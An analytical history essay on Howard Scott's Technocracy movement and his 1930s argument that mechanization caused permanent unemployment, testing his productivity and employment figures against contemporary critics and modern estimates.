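# Howard Scott's argument that mechanization causes permanent unemployment

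## Who Howard Scott was and what he argued

Howard Scott (1890–1970) led the American Technocracy movement, which wanted engineers and scientists to run the economy of North America without money, prices or debt. He became famous in the winter of 1932–33, near the bottom of the Great Depression, for arguing that machines were putting people permanently out of work. Industry needed fewer hours of human labor each year to make a given quantity of goods, and Scott held that the reduction had become so large that the workers it displaced would never find jobs again. He concluded that mass unemployment was permanent and would keep growing under what he called the Price System, meaning any economy, capitalist or communist, that distributes goods through prices and money.

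### From the Technical Alliance to Technocracy Inc.

Scott appeared in New York around the end of the First World War. In letters from 1964, which he published in *History and Purpose of Technocracy* (Scott, 1965), he dated his first office to July 1918. By 1920 his group, the Technical Alliance, had a floor on West 35th Street and a leaflet that named prominent people, including the economist Thorstein Veblen and the electrical engineer Charles Steinmetz. Leon Ardzrooni, a colleague of Veblen's, complained that nobody had consulted most of the people listed, including Veblen. The Alliance did some paid research for the railroad unions and for the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, and broke up in 1921.

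That February, Scott had explained his ideas in an interview with the *New York World*, which Technocracy Inc. reprinted in *The Words and Wisdom of Howard Scott*. He talked about waste, by which he meant idle men, duplicated effort and resources used up for nothing. He said the country could have "immediate prosperity" if the technicians got together and eliminated the idleness and duplicated effort. He did not blame machines for the idleness in the interview. He began claiming that they had made unemployment permanent later, with the Depression.

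Some of the rest of Scott's argument resembles that of Veblen, whose 1919 articles became the book *The Engineers and the Price System*. Scott said that he had read nothing by Veblen before they met in 1918, and that he objected to Veblen's call for a "Soviet of Technicians". Even Temple (1944), a hostile critic, thought Scott's claim to have worked out his ideas independently "may well be true".

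Scott spent the 1920s talking in Greenwich Village. His second chance came when Walter Rautenstrauch, a professor of industrial engineering at Columbia University, gave him a room there. Scott and about three dozen unemployed engineers, architects and draftsmen began the Energy Survey of North America, a project to chart output, energy use and employment in one industry after another. In a radio address, Scott put its administrative spending for all of 1932 at less than $1,200. A December 1932 profile in Time reported that charts of about 50 industries were ready for display, and that the group talked of 300 more it considered too significant to reveal and promised 3,000 eventually.

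In June 1932 Scott reported on the survey to the American Statistical Association, and by the end of the year he was a national sensation. The Spectator's *Technocracy* (1933) told British readers on 6 January that "All America is talking" of technocracy. Unemployment largely explains the attention, because Scott said he had charts showing why the jobs had gone. Estimates of the number of Americans out of work were between 3.25 and 4 million for March 1930 and between 13.6 and 16 million for March 1933, in a country of roughly 123 million people. American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia* gives an unemployment rate of at least 25 percent for that winter.

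The business statistician Roger Babson called technocracy "bunk and nonsense" and said that blaming the depression on machinery was "a lie". Rautenstrauch answered that Babson had not informed himself on the data, according to *Technocracy*, a newspaper dispatch sent from New York on 14 December 1932. But most of the charts were unpublished, so Babson could hardly have done so, and readers had to take a good deal on Scott's word.

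Scott was an unreliable source about his own background. Members of the Technical Alliance had believed that he held a doctorate from the technical university at Charlottenburg in Germany. Time found instead that he had worked in a cement-pouring gang at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, in 1918, and had later run a small paint and floor polish business. American Heritage, drawing on the work of his biographer, William Akin, reports that he had little formal education and that a government investigation after the war charged him with "gross waste, inefficiency, and shoddy workmanship". This history is a reason for caution about any figure for which Scott is the only source, though it does not make his argument false.

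On 13 January 1933 Scott spoke at the Hotel Pierre in New York to 400 bankers, industrialists, economists and artists, and to a nationwide radio audience. The speech was a failure, and within days Rautenstrauch and Columbia's president, Nicholas Murray Butler, had dissociated the university from him. A reviewer for the *Virginia Quarterly Review* hoped that the ousting would not reduce public interest in the technocrats' ideas, because their main allegation, that mechanical proficiency had invalidated some basic economic and political institutions, was "accurate".

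Scott founded Technocracy Inc. that March and directed it until he died. Some twenty other organizations were already using the name when he founded it, and he complained of magazines that had no connection with him. Lurid forecasts published under the name may therefore not be his. The cover of The Technocrats Magazine (1933) carried the warning "thirty million out of work in 1933", but that figure should not be attributed to Scott without better evidence.

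### Who wrote what

Scott's best-known statements date from a few weeks on either side of New Year 1933. "Technocracy Speaks" appeared in *The Living Age* in December 1932, and *Harper's* published a longer article, "Technology Smashes the Price System", in January. Technocracy Inc. later reissued the *Harper's* article in condensed form, with an introduction by Berge, *Consensus For Change* (1990). A short book, *Introduction to Technocracy* (1933), followed the two articles. Ackerman, Ward and colleagues edited it, and the publisher sold it as the work of "Howard Scott and others".

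A later edition credits the book's second part, "The Technologist Looks at Social Phenomena", to Frederick Ackerman, a New York architect who had been in the Technical Alliance. Ackerman's part contains the reasoning that links machines to joblessness and nearly all the employment figures. Scott's own chapter mostly repeats the magazine article "Technocracy Speaks", with small changes that include dropping the statement that "Technocracy proposes no solution".

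Ackerman wrote the most explicit version of the argument known by Scott's name. There is no sign that the two disagreed. They both used the survey's data, and often the same sentences.

### Why energy

Both men thought that economists were using an unreliable unit of measurement, because the value of the dollar changed. Ackerman cited a headline announcing that the slump had cut the value of American farms to $45 billion, from $79 billion at the end of the war. The land, buildings and machinery had not shrunk nearly that much. Nobody who had to make a power station work would accept a unit that varied like this, when calories and foot-pounds are fixed.

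Scott therefore saw wealth as a physical process. Time's *Technocrats* quoted him defining it as "the conversion of energy into products and services", whereas wealth under the Price System consisted of claims on other people's debts. He divided history into two periods by energy use. For some six thousand years, the human body was the main engine available to any society, and no society used more than about 2,000 kilogram-calories of extraneous energy (energy from outside the human body) per person per day. By 1929 the American figure had passed 150,000. This is consistent with his other figures, since 27,000 trillion British thermal units a year shared among 122 million people comes to about 153,000 kilogram-calories per person per day.

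Scott linked energy to jobs through a rate of exchange. He wrote in both versions of his text that technology could now substitute energy for man-hours (a man-hour is one person working for one hour) on the basis that 1,500,000 foot-pounds equals one man's time for eight hours. A foot-pound is the work of lifting one pound by one foot. Scott's figure is equivalent to about a tenth of a horsepower sustained for eight hours, or a little over half a kilowatt-hour. Ackerman noted that the more efficient power stations burned less than a pound of coal per kilowatt-hour. On those figures, a power station could match a day of human muscle work by burning roughly half a pound of coal.

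The most startling numbers of the craze come from this equation. A 300,000-horsepower turbine matches three million men at a tenth of a horsepower each, or nine million if it runs three shifts and each man works one. The billion horsepower installed in the United States equals ten billion men, more than five times the population of the earth.

The equation is sound physics, but it has a serious gap as a guide to employment because it counts only muscle. Bookkeepers and machine inspectors are paid for work that takes very little physical energy, and American Heritage reasonably asks how Scott meant to measure the energy involved in a service business. The figure of ten billion men is also a problem. It is about eighty times the American population, so most of that horsepower was doing work that nobody had done before, not replacing workers. Ackerman partly concedes this when he writes that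 modern energy flows let industry make things that were impossible to make without them. Horsepower alone therefore shows little about jobs, and the argument also needs figures on labor.

### The argument in four premises

The key figure is man-hours per unit, the labor time that goes into one car, one ton of iron or one barrel of flour. It is the inverse of output per man-hour, so when one halves, the other doubles.

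The technocrats tended to conflate displacement with technological unemployment. Displacement is the loss of particular jobs to a machine or process, whether or not the workers find other jobs. Technological unemployment is joblessness across the whole economy caused by labor-saving technology rather than by a slump in demand. If a town's weavers lose their jobs to machines but all find work at a new car plant, the town has had a great deal of displacement but no technological unemployment.

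Neither Scott nor Ackerman numbered his premises, but their case comes to this:

1. Man-hours per unit are falling toward zero.
2. Past a certain point an industry sheds workers even as its output grows.
3. New industries no longer absorb the workers whom older industries shed.
4. Under the Price System, lost wages mean lost buyers.

Therefore, unemployment must keep rising until society abolishes the Price System.

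Ackerman states the premise without qualification, writing that the man-hours needed per unit of output had declined steadily for a century and were "approaching the limit of zero in all our best practices". He gives figures for automobiles of 1,291 man-hours per car in 1904, 133 in 1923 and 92 in 1929. Critics soon attacked many of the group's productivity figures. Even accurate figures for "best practices" would not establish how much labor the average plant needed.

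The claim that growing industries shed workers rests on arithmetic. An industry's total labor is its output multiplied by its man-hours per unit. If the working day stays the same length, employment rises when output grows by 5 percent a year and man-hours per unit fall by 3 percent, but it falls when output grows by 3 percent and man-hours per unit fall by 5 percent. Ackerman's car makers reached the point of falling employment in 1923. Between then and 1929, they raised output by 34 percent, from 4.18 million cars to 5.62 million, but man-hours per car fell by 31 percent and the workforce shrank from 241,356 to 226,116. Flour milling followed the same course, going from a peak of 39,400 wage earners in 1914 to 27,000 in 1929, though the mills were grinding more wheat than ever.

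In these cases jobs disappeared while output rose, although the car figures leave out the plants that made bodies and accessories, where some of the work may have gone. The arithmetic also doesn't show that employment must peak in every industry, because that requires growth in output to slow while mechanization continues. Ackerman thought this slowdown had begun in about 1921, when, by his estimate, the combined growth curve of the basic American industries passed its point of inflection.

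Even if all of that is right, the country could still have full employment if the people leaving flour mills found work elsewhere. Ackerman accepted that this had happened after 1850. He wrote that expanding industry took displaced workers back because building the new machinery required enormous numbers of people with hand tools. By the 1930s, he argued, machines were making the machines, so a new industry would hire for a few years, mechanize, and then shed workers like the old ones. The claim that unemployment would be permanent depends on this step, but Ackerman gives it only one paragraph and no statistics.

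Ackerman introduces the Price System with a dilemma. If production levels off at a comfortable standard of living, firms will keep cutting costs, which means cutting jobs. If everyone is kept at work instead, rising output per man-hour will produce more goods than the country can use. The premise about lost buyers makes the problem worse, since workers without wages have no money to spend, though neither chapter of the book states that link explicitly. Scott also had an argument about debt and the growth needed to pay interest.

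The technocrats supported sharing the remaining work by shortening everybody's hours. The Spectator described their plan as a four-day week of four-hour days, with payment in "energy certificates" instead of money. In Scott's version the certificates would expire at the end of each production cycle, so that nobody could save or lend them. But he denied that an economy could make the change while it still tied income to hours worked and production to profit. He objected to wages as much as to unemployment, and he expected the Price System to keep putting more people out of work for as long as it lasted. In a July 1933 speech to a convention of teachers, which Technocracy Inc. reprinted, he said that at the present trend "it will not be long until you have 20 ..."

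## Did the labor needed per unit of output fall as fast as Scott said?

American industry cut its man-hours per unit in the early twentieth century, and some industries cut them very fast. Scott went further and assumed that man-hours per unit were heading toward zero. Most of the evidence for this is in a few pages of *Introduction to Technocracy*, where Ackerman and colleagues give figures for the most advanced plants and machines alongside averages for whole industries. Output per man had risen as much as a thousandfold over hand methods in the most advanced plants, while the industry averages show gains ranging from 38 percent to fourteenfold.

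### The best plants and machines

The most striking numbers compare an old method with the best equipment of about 1930.

| Task | Old method | New method | Gain per man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilling an acre | 96 man-hours with a spade | 0.088 man-hours with a large tractor rig | 1,091-fold |
| Making bricks | 450 per man per day | 300,000 per day with 20 men | 33-fold |
| Mining iron ore | 800 tons per man per year | 20,000 tons per man per year | 25-fold |
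| Making pig iron | 25 tons per man per year | 10,000 tons per man per year | 400-fold |
| Making lamp globes | Rate not given | 650,000 per machine per day | 550-fold |

The tilling figure depends heavily on the assumption that farmers dug with spades. American farmers of 1830 had plows and draft animals, and an acre was traditionally about what a team of oxen could plow in a day. Starting from twelve man-hours an acre instead of 96 would reduce the gain to about 136-fold. Time printed a related claim that the 1929 wheat crop would have taken six million men by the methods of 1830 and only 4,000 with the best equipment. But the 4,000 would only have planted the crop, and the number was an estimate, since nobody had farmed the whole country with that equipment.

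The technocrats based a worse exaggeration on the brick figure. According to Time's *Science* column, they said that a hundred men working steadily in fewer than a dozen plants could make all the bricks the country needed. At 15,000 bricks per man per day, a hundred men would make about 450 million bricks in a 300-day working year, or fewer than four per American.

Time gave the lamp machine's speed as 442 bulbs a minute in one article and 540 in another, and said in both that it "replaces 10,000 men". If output per man rose 550-fold, about 18 people still worked on a machine that did the work of 10,000. But probably no one dismissed 10,000 glassworkers to make room for it. In testimony printed in *Unemployment in the United States*, William Green, president of the American Federation of Labor, told a congressional committee in about 1930 that a man had once made forty bulbs a day, and that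 a later machine made 73,000 in 24 hours. Compared with that earlier machine, the one in Time replaced about nine machines and their crews.

Green gave many other examples. At a radio company, three operatives could make 2,000 tubes an hour, where forty had made 150, a gain of nearly 180-fold per operative. In another firm's machine shop the gain was eightfold. Green, a union leader, was describing these gains to Congress before the Energy Survey had published anything, so Scott did not make up the phenomenon.

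These examples all concern single operations, but a finished product takes many. The A. O. Smith plant in Milwaukee, which both Green and Ackerman cited, could make 10,000 automobile frames a day with 208 men. On an eight-hour day, that is ten minutes of labor per frame. A car still took 92 man-hours to build in 1929, so eliminating the remaining frame labor would have cut the total by only about 0.2 percent.

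### Whole industries

The book describes its figures for cars and flour as "merely averages from industries selected at random". They support the premise much better than the lamp machine does, and the car figures are impressive. Man-hours per car fell from 1,291 to 92 in 25 years, a fourteenfold reduction, or about 10 percent a year. The decline slowed to about 6 percent a year between 1923 and 1929.

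With hours per worker included, the arithmetic of jobs is:

employment = output × man-hours per unit ÷ hours per worker

In 1923 the industry made 4,180,450 cars at 133 man-hours each. That took 556 million man-hours, or 2,304 for each of its 241,356 workers. In 1929 it made 5,621,715 cars at 92 man-hours each, which took 517 million man-hours, or 2,287 for each of its 226,116 workers. Hours per worker hardly changed, so employment depended on output and man-hours per car. Output rose 34 percent and man-hours per car fell 31 percent, so total man-hours fell 7 percent. Employment fell slightly less, by about 6 percent, because each worker worked slightly fewer hours.

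With output growing that fast, the carmakers could have cut man-hours per car by a quarter without a net loss of jobs. They cut slightly more and lost about 15,000 jobs in six years.

Steel fits Scott's argument less well. Time reported the technocrats' figures as 600 million man-hours for 11 million tons in 1900 and 770 million man-hours for 58 million tons in 1929. Man-hours per ton therefore fell from about 55 to 13. (The technocrats gave 70 for 1900, which does not match their totals.) Output per man-hour rose fourfold, or about 5 percent a year. But total man-hours in steel rose by 28 percent, because output grew faster than man-hours per ton fell.

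The gain was small in flour milling, one of the technocrats' main examples. The mills ground 471 million bushels of wheat with 32,200 wage earners in 1899, and 546 million with 27,000 in 1929. Wheat ground per worker therefore rose 38 percent in thirty years, or about 1 percent a year. Output per hour probably rose by more, since working weeks generally became shorter. If the millers' week had gone from sixty hours to fifty, the gain per hour would be 66 percent, which is still an ordinary rate of progress over thirty years.

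Ackerman's railroad figures for employment and freight end in different years. Employment fell from 2,160,000 in 1920 to 1,518,000 in 1930, while freight was 6.3 percent greater in 1929 than in 1920. Together these figures suggest a 51 percent gain in freight per worker, but that compares the traffic of a boom year with the workforce of a slump year. If the railroads had begun laying people off by 1930, the gain to 1929 must have been smaller.

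The technocrats also made a surprisingly modest estimate for the economy as a whole. They told Time that each worker would need to work only 660 hours a year to produce everything the country required, about 70 percent less than the roughly 2,300 hours a car worker put in. That would have been a remarkable reduction, but 660 hours is far from zero, and the estimate assumed a thorough reorganization of industry.

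### What the critics found wrong

Critics complained that Scott presented the best plant as if it were the industry. The book is more careful than its reputation suggests, attributing the 10,000 tons of pig iron per man to "our best blast furnace technique" and describing man-hours as approaching zero only in "best practices". Wayne Parrish, who popularized Scott's work in the magazine *New Outlook*, left out this qualification when he wrote that man-hours per unit "have dropped in recent years to levels approaching zero". Edgar Hardcastle (1933), in *Technocracy: Old Fallacies in a New Disguise*, quoted that sentence and attacked it from a Marxist position. Temple adds that Scott sometimes referred to plants that existed only as ideas as though they were running.

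Hardcastle had a good explanation of why the average plant lags so far behind the best. New equipment is expensive, workers need training to use it, and patents restrict who can have it. After counting these costs, a firm rarely finds the new method so much better that it replaces the old one outright, and the two usually operate side by side for years. In his example, electricity was only then becoming the main source of light and power, although the principles of the dynamo were a century old and electric lighting had been sold for fifty years.

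Another complaint was that the examples left out some of the labor involved. Workers also had to build the flour mills and blast furnaces, dig their fuel, bring them raw material and carry away what they made. Temple describes a road-building machine that, according to Scott, laid eight miles of surface a day with two workers. About 35 trucks supplied it, and a large gang of laborers built feeder lanes for it. With one driver per truck, the crew would be 37, not counting the gang.

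Old methods needed supplies too, so leaving out the labor of producing supplies exaggerates the gain only if that labor had become a larger share of the total. The book's figures for iron suggest that it had. A ton of pig iron takes roughly two tons of ore. Thirty men at the best furnace made 300,000 tons of iron a year, and at the best mine's rate, another thirty would be needed to dig the ore. Counting the miners therefore halves output per man, from 10,000 tons to 5,000. A century earlier, one miner could dig enough ore for sixteen ironworkers, so counting miners makes little difference. Including them in both periods reduces the gain from 400-fold to about 210-fold, and this still leaves out the workers in coal mines, coke ovens and railroads. Nobody could do the full calculation in 1933. Hardcastle noted that a US government committee on technological unemployment had just reported that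 the necessary figures for separate trades were not available.

Some of Scott's figures were also wrong. John Jones (2003), in *Denouement*, credits the best-known corrections to John Van Deventer, editor of the trade journal *Iron Age*. Scott claimed that output per worker in the iron industry had increased 650-fold over fifty years, but Van Deventer put the increase at 23-fold. Scott also claimed that a flour worker produced 30,000 barrels a day, when the true figure was 500.

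Jones cites neither an issue of *Iron Age* nor a historian for these numbers, so they need some caution. *Technocracy Scored by Mason as Nation's Newest Fad for Depression Struck Americans*, a Harvard Crimson article from the time, partly supports the iron figure. In it, the economist E. S. Mason mentioned reports that the technocrats had overstated the fifty-year increase in steel output per labor hour by a factor of 20. Since 650 is about 28 times 23, Mason may have heard a rough version of the same correction.

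Van Deventer's 23-fold figure is evidence against the 650-fold claim, but it does not refute the book's figure of a 400-fold gain in pig iron. The book's figure covers a century, and two successive half-centuries of 23-fold growth would multiply output per worker by 529. (Parrish gave 4,000 tons per man instead of 10,000, which makes the gain over the century 160-fold.) Growing 23-fold in half a century is also very fast, at about 6.5 percent a year.

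The flour claim is easier to check, and it is absurd. A barrel of flour takes about 4.6 bushels of wheat, so the mills of 1929 produced about 119 million barrels. At 30,000 barrels per man per day, thirteen men could have produced that in 300 days. The industry had 27,000 wage earners, who averaged about 15 barrels a day each. Even Van Deventer's 500 barrels cannot be an industry average, since it implies a workforce of about 800. It presumably describes an efficient mill, or only the men who tended the rollers. Hardcastle reports that the technocrats put a miller in ancient Athens at one and a half barrels a day. On that basis, the average American flour worker produced about ten times as much as the Athenian, while the technocrats advertised a 20,000-fold gain.

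These mistakes mattered because Scott claimed the authority of engineering. The American Engineering Council, which represented the profession's societies, accused the technocrats of unprofessional activity, questionable data and unwarranted conclusions, by Jones's account. Time's *Science* column quoted the Council as calling technocracy the "cleverest pseudo-scientific hoax yet perpetrated". "Hoax" seems too strong, because the technocrats' automobile figures fit together fairly well, but "questionable data" was fair. Scott would not defend the numbers. He said at the Hotel Pierre that "we do not have to answer our critics" and that time would tell.

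A reviewer in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Hanover Browsing* column was kinder to the technocrats and, I think, closer to the truth. The reviewer called their statements about displacement and man-hours "somewhat inflated" but said independent data bore out the trends within limits.

### How fast productivity was really growing

Hardcastle tried to replace the technocrats' figures with a realistic rate. Between 1920 and 1929, factory employment in the United States fell by 6 percent and factory output rose by 36 percent. He concluded that output per worker had grown by "nearly 7 per cent" a year. The correct figure is about 4.2 percent a year compounded, since dividing 1.36 by 0.94 gives a rise of about 45 percent over nine years. His error weakened his own case, because the lower figure is even further from what Scott's admirers were claiming. The corrected rate is still at least twice the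 British rate, which Hardcastle gave as under 2 percent a year for 1924 to 1930.

He also argued that if the labor needed in production had really dropped almost to zero, unemployment would be near 100 percent, yet the technocrats themselves put it at no more than 20 percent. His conclusion doesn't follow, because employment depends on output as well as on man-hours per unit. An economy could need very little labor for each lamp bulb and still employ everybody if it made enough bulbs and other things. Scott's argument has the same gap if it rests only on falling man-hours per unit.

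Modern estimates suggest that the labor needed per unit of output fell rapidly but not spectacularly. The economic historian Alexander Field, in *A Great Leap Forward* (2011), estimates that output per hour in the private nonfarm economy grew by about 2.3 percent a year in the 1920s and at about the same rate from 1929 to 1941. He also estimates total factor productivity, which measures output against labor and capital combined. In manufacturing, it grew by about 5 percent a year in the 1920s, which was exceptionally fast, and by about 2.6 percent a year from 1929 to 1941. Field argues that the Depression years were the most technologically progressive of the century. Gerben Bakker, Nicholas Crafts and Pieter Woltjer, in a 2019 article in the *Economic Journal*, reject that ranking and estimate slower growth in total factor productivity than earlier work had, though they too describe a technologically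 progressive economy.

Scott was right that the labor needed per unit of output was falling, and that it fell unusually fast in factories in the 1920s, but he overstated the decline. At 2.3 percent a year, the labor needed for a given quantity of goods halves in about thirty years, and after a century about a tenth of it remains.

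## Why Scott thought the lost jobs would never be replaced

Machines had been replacing workers for more than a century before 1929, and most of those workers had eventually found other jobs. Scott therefore had to explain why displaced workers would stop finding new jobs. He and Ackerman argued that the old industries were no longer growing fast enough to keep their workers and that the new ones would not need many. Scott also argued that workers without wages could not buy what the machines made.

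### Industries past their peak

Ackerman thought all the basic industries followed the same course. Growth speeds up for some decades, reaches an inflection point (1900 for the railroads, by his estimate) and then slows. The number of plants rises and then falls. The clay products industry had 2,121 plants in 1849, 6,535 in 1889 and only 1,749 in 1929, although its capacity was still increasing. Employment peaks when machines begin to replace workers faster than the industry expands.

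Railroad jobs disappeared for more than one reason, although Scott's figures seem to support his argument very clearly. Ackerman and colleagues give 2,160,000 employees in 1920, 1,518,000 in 1930 and 1,164,000 in December 1931. The Marxist writer Lewis Corey put railroad productivity 20 percent higher in 1930 than in 1920. If that means output per worker, the railroads of 1930 could have carried the traffic of 1920 with 1.8 million people. Higher productivity would then account for 360,000 of the 642,000 jobs lost between 1920 and 1930, and the other 282,000 would have disappeared because the railroads had less to carry.

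Technology explains even less of the last drop. Between 1930 and December 1931 the railroads cut 354,000 workers, or 23 percent. To carry the same traffic without them, the railroads would have had to raise output per worker by 30 percent in under two years, after taking ten years to raise it by 20 percent. At the earlier pace, mechanization would have eliminated about 40,000 jobs in a year and a half. The slump must have caused nearly all the other losses, but Ackerman gives no traffic figure for 1931 to show this.

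Corey's *The Decline of American Capitalism* (1934) gives better evidence for the premise. To keep workers employed, he wrote, "Production must grow faster than productivity." This follows from the arithmetic of output and man-hours, as long as working hours stay the same. American factories met the condition between 1899 and 1909, when output rose by 59 percent and productivity by 16 percent, and they took on about 2.2 million more wage workers. The main industries failed to meet it between 1919 and 1929.

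| Industry, 1919–29 | Rise in productivity | Rise in output | Implied change in labor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | just over 40% | 38% | about −1% |
| Railroads | 12.5% | 2.5% | −9% |
| Agriculture | 30% | 20% | −8% |

Corey put the total displacement at 1,155,000 workers. So what the premise describes did happen in several large industries at once, before the Depression. In manufacturing, though, slightly faster growth in output would have prevented any loss. Corey also left shops, offices and services out of the calculation. He admitted that employment there was growing much faster than in production, but thought it could not grow fast enough to absorb everyone.

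### Could new industries take the workers back?

Ackerman argued that building machines had reemployed displaced workers only as long as people did it by hand. But even in the nineteenth century, machine building can have replaced only some of the lost jobs. A manufacturer buys a labor-saving machine because it costs less than the wages it saves. If building the machine took as much labor as it replaced, at similar wages, there would be no reason to buy it. Most of the new jobs had to come from people buying more goods, or different ones, and Ackerman needed to show that this had stopped.

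In his speeches, Scott mostly gave more examples of machines displacing workers. He liked to tell union members about the glass blowers, whose union had once been so exclusive that a man had to be born into it, until machines eliminated the trade. The technical change was real, and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) reported that automatic bottle machines cut labor by 86 to 97 percent compared with the best hand process. Scott also described a new mechanical cotton picker that gathered 8,200 pounds in seven and a half hours, when a man seldom picked more than 100 pounds in eight. He expected it to send two million pickers to the relief rolls. He told the Chicago painters' union in 1936 that thousands of would-be glass blowers were walking the streets. But he gave no figures for how many had found other work, which he needed to show that lost jobs were not replaced.

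Economists expected such people to find work through what they called compensation, in which labor-saving technology lowers prices or raises incomes, people spend the difference, and the spending creates jobs elsewhere. Paul Douglas, an economist and later a senator, explained the theory to a congressional committee in 1930, in testimony printed in *Unemployment in the United States*. He imagined a port where 1,000 men shared enough work for an average of 600, at $30 each for a full week. The weekly payroll was $18,000, or $18 a man. If the port organized the work better and kept only 700 men, each would earn nearly $26. Douglas calculated that these men would together have $5,600 more to spend each week, which would create openings for the 300 who lost their jobs.

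A committee member named Sumners kept asking about the 300 workers, who now had no money. He had found a flaw in the argument. Without Douglas's rounding, the 700 gain $5,400 a week and the 300 lose the same amount, at $18 each. The payroll is $18,000 before and after, so there is no additional spending to create jobs. The same thing happens when a factory installs a machine and passes the whole saving to its customers, who gain what the displaced workers have lost.

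This is a problem for Scott's argument as well as Douglas's. Scott's argument requires total buying power to shrink, but it has stayed the same.

Dankert, who taught economics at Dartmouth College, answered the technocrats directly in *Economic Aspects of Mechanical Progress* (1933). He pointed out that displaced workers still spend their savings or buy on credit, and that firms pay wages to make goods before they have sold them, so spending can rise enough to start the rehiring. But savings run out, and shops do not give credit to the unemployed for long. Dankert conceded that economists did not fully understand how the economy reabsorbed displaced workers.

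He was more convincing on the mistake of assuming that the amount of work is fixed. If a lower price raises sales enough, the industry that installed the machines may end up hiring. If people already have all the flour they want, the mills will cut jobs, but their customers will have money left over for something else. If the manufacturer keeps the price up, profits rise, and the owners can spend them, invest them or put them in a bank that lends them out.

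That last step had failed in 1933. Dankert acknowledged that banks had plenty to lend and that businesses were not borrowing because they were unsure of the future. He also expected some older workers never to get steady jobs again, because employers discriminated by age. He wanted retraining and unemployment insurance for displaced workers.

In a 1931 book, Douglas and Aaron Director allowed only for temporary obstacles, such as weak competition or the time workers and spending take to move between industries. Hans Neisser went further in criticizing his profession. In a 1942 article that EconoSpeak's *The 'Technology' Trap* (2014) quotes at length, he argued that theory did not justify ruling out permanent technological unemployment, though he thought the public "vastly exaggerates" how much of it there was.

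Some evidence from the 1920s suggests that reabsorption was slowing. Corey's estimates for factories, coal mines, railroads and building put unemployment at 7.9 percent in the prosperous years 1910–13 and 9.5 percent in 1927–29. *Unemployment in the United States* cites union records showing 9 percent of members out of work in June 1929, when industrial output was at a record high. Scott could fairly say that the boom had not employed everybody. But Corey's estimates rose by less than two percentage points in the industries most exposed to machinery, which is far from enough to show that new work had stopped appearing.

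### Wages, debt and missing buyers

In March 1935 Scott told the University of Pennsylvania Club that purchasing power depended on total wages, which were proportional to man-hours. By this reasoning, every machine that eliminated man-hours also eliminated customers. The argument leaves out the hourly wage. If output per man-hour doubles and hourly pay doubles with it, workers earn the same total wages in half the hours. If pay does not rise, somebody else receives the money, as in Douglas's port. Scott needed to explain why those people would not spend it.

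He found one in debt. Ackerman had set out the first part of the argument. A small, rich minority, he argued, owned most of industry and reinvested most of its return, which he took to be 5 percent a year. To keep paying 5 percent on the growing investment, industry had to grow by 5 percent every year indefinitely. At that rate output doubles about every 14 years and grows more than 130-fold in a century, which Ackerman called a physical impossibility.

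Scott used this to explain why the trouble had stayed hidden until 1929. As long as the economy grew by more than 5 percent a year, businesses could borrow to build new plants, and the wages of the people building them made up for the purchasing power that consumer-goods workers lacked. In an Edmonton lecture reprinted by Technocracy Inc., he said Americans had created $12 billion to $15 billion of new debt a year between the war and 1929. Five percent interest on the $238 billion he gave for total debt in 1935 is about $12 billion, so by his figures new borrowing roughly matched the interest on old borrowing. Once growth slowed, owners would have nowhere to invest their returns, and the gap in purchasing power would open.

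This is the best part of Scott's economics, because it identifies money that people receive but may not spend. The 5 percent requirement is too strict, however, because owners who spend their interest on food and holidays do not need the economy to grow. Interest rates can also fall, and Scott noted that they were falling, citing a Canadian loan at under 1 percent. Slower growth would lower investors' returns without ending the Price System.

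Scott added that population growth had dropped from 1.8 million people a year to under 800,000 and would stop by about 1940, leaving business without new customers. Even if the forecast were right, the workforce would eventually stop growing too. Slower population growth might reduce demand for new houses, but it does not obviously leave a larger share of people unemployed.

A reviewer in the *Virginia Quarterly Review*, who stated the technocrats' case more clearly than they had, explained why lower prices could not easily restore the lost demand. When prices fall, firms with heavy fixed costs resist cutting production. They mechanize further to save money, and lay off more people. Lower prices help customers, but they can ruin debtors first, because debts stay the same in dollars and each dollar owed takes more goods to repay. By Ackerman's figures, farm income fell from $16.9 billion in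 1919 to $6.9 billion in 1931, so a mortgage payment fixed in 1919 would have taken nearly two and a half times as large a share of the average farmer's income by 1931.

The United States tried shorter hours in 1933, when the National Recovery Administration, a New Deal agency, introduced industry codes that spread the available work among more people. Corey reports that employment in 312 New England factories, most of them under the codes, rose by 20.7 percent between June and October, while total man-hours rose by only 1.3 percent. In New York City, employment rose by 20 percent over three months and payrolls by 13 percent, so the average worker earned about 6 percent less. Sharing the work clearly created jobs, but buying power grew less than employment. Dankert supported work-sharing only as an emergency measure, and warned that if employers had to cut hours without cutting pay, some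 would buy more machines.

Public spending was the remedy Scott mocked most. He said Washington was creating debt because private business no longer could, and that the economy would fall further when the money stopped. Yet in December 1935 he told a New York audience that several million more people would have been out of work without the government's billions. That is a large concession, because it means the Price System could put people back to work when somebody spent enough. The dispute is then about how long a government can keep spending.

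### Machines or a collapse in demand?

The rival explanation of the Depression was that spending had collapsed, so factories with the same machines as before sold less, made less and laid off workers. Mechanization and a collapse in spending would both cause unemployment, but if mechanization had been the cause, output should have held up while employment fell, and instead output fell steeply after 1929.

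Corey's figures for Germany suggest that falling output reduced the need for labor more than rising productivity did. In 1932 output was 40 percent below its 1929 level and productivity was 17 percent above it. The fall in output alone would have reduced the labor needed by 40 percent, and the rise in productivity alone by about 15 percent. For the United States, he cites a National Bureau estimate that output per man-hour rose 12 percent between 1929 and 1932, enough to make the same goods with 11 percent fewer man-hours. (Scott claimed a rise of 39.2 percent from January 1930 to August 1933.) In the four American industries that Corey tracked, unemployment rose from 9.5 percent in 1927–29 to an average of 35.2 percent in 1930–33. Mechanization at the rate the Bureau estimated cannot explain most of that increase.

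Dankert concluded that a depression would have occurred in the early 1930s even without important inventions, but that rapid technological change had made it worse. His conclusion fits the evidence better than Scott's account.

Scott acknowledged that the slump had caused part of the unemployment. In October 1935 he said that a return to the output of 1929 would re-employ only five million of the roughly 12 million people he counted as unemployed. Hugh Johnson, who ran the National Recovery Administration, similarly expected four million to remain jobless at that level of output, and Corey expected seven to nine million. None of these figures shows that the remaining unemployment would be permanent, because they cover only a return to 1929 output. With a larger workforce and better machines, the country would need to produce considerably more than that to employ everyone.

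The real disagreement was therefore about whether output could rise far beyond its old peak. Scott and Corey thought it could not under the existing system. Hardcastle, though a Marxist like Corey, had argued in 1933 that the technocrats were wrong to think capitalism could not recover from its crises. In his account, owners close factories when goods pile up, weaker firms fail, the surplus clears and production expands again. He thought new trades would employ some of the displaced workers, partly by supplying luxuries to the rich, and public works would employ others. The rest would live on relief or charity.

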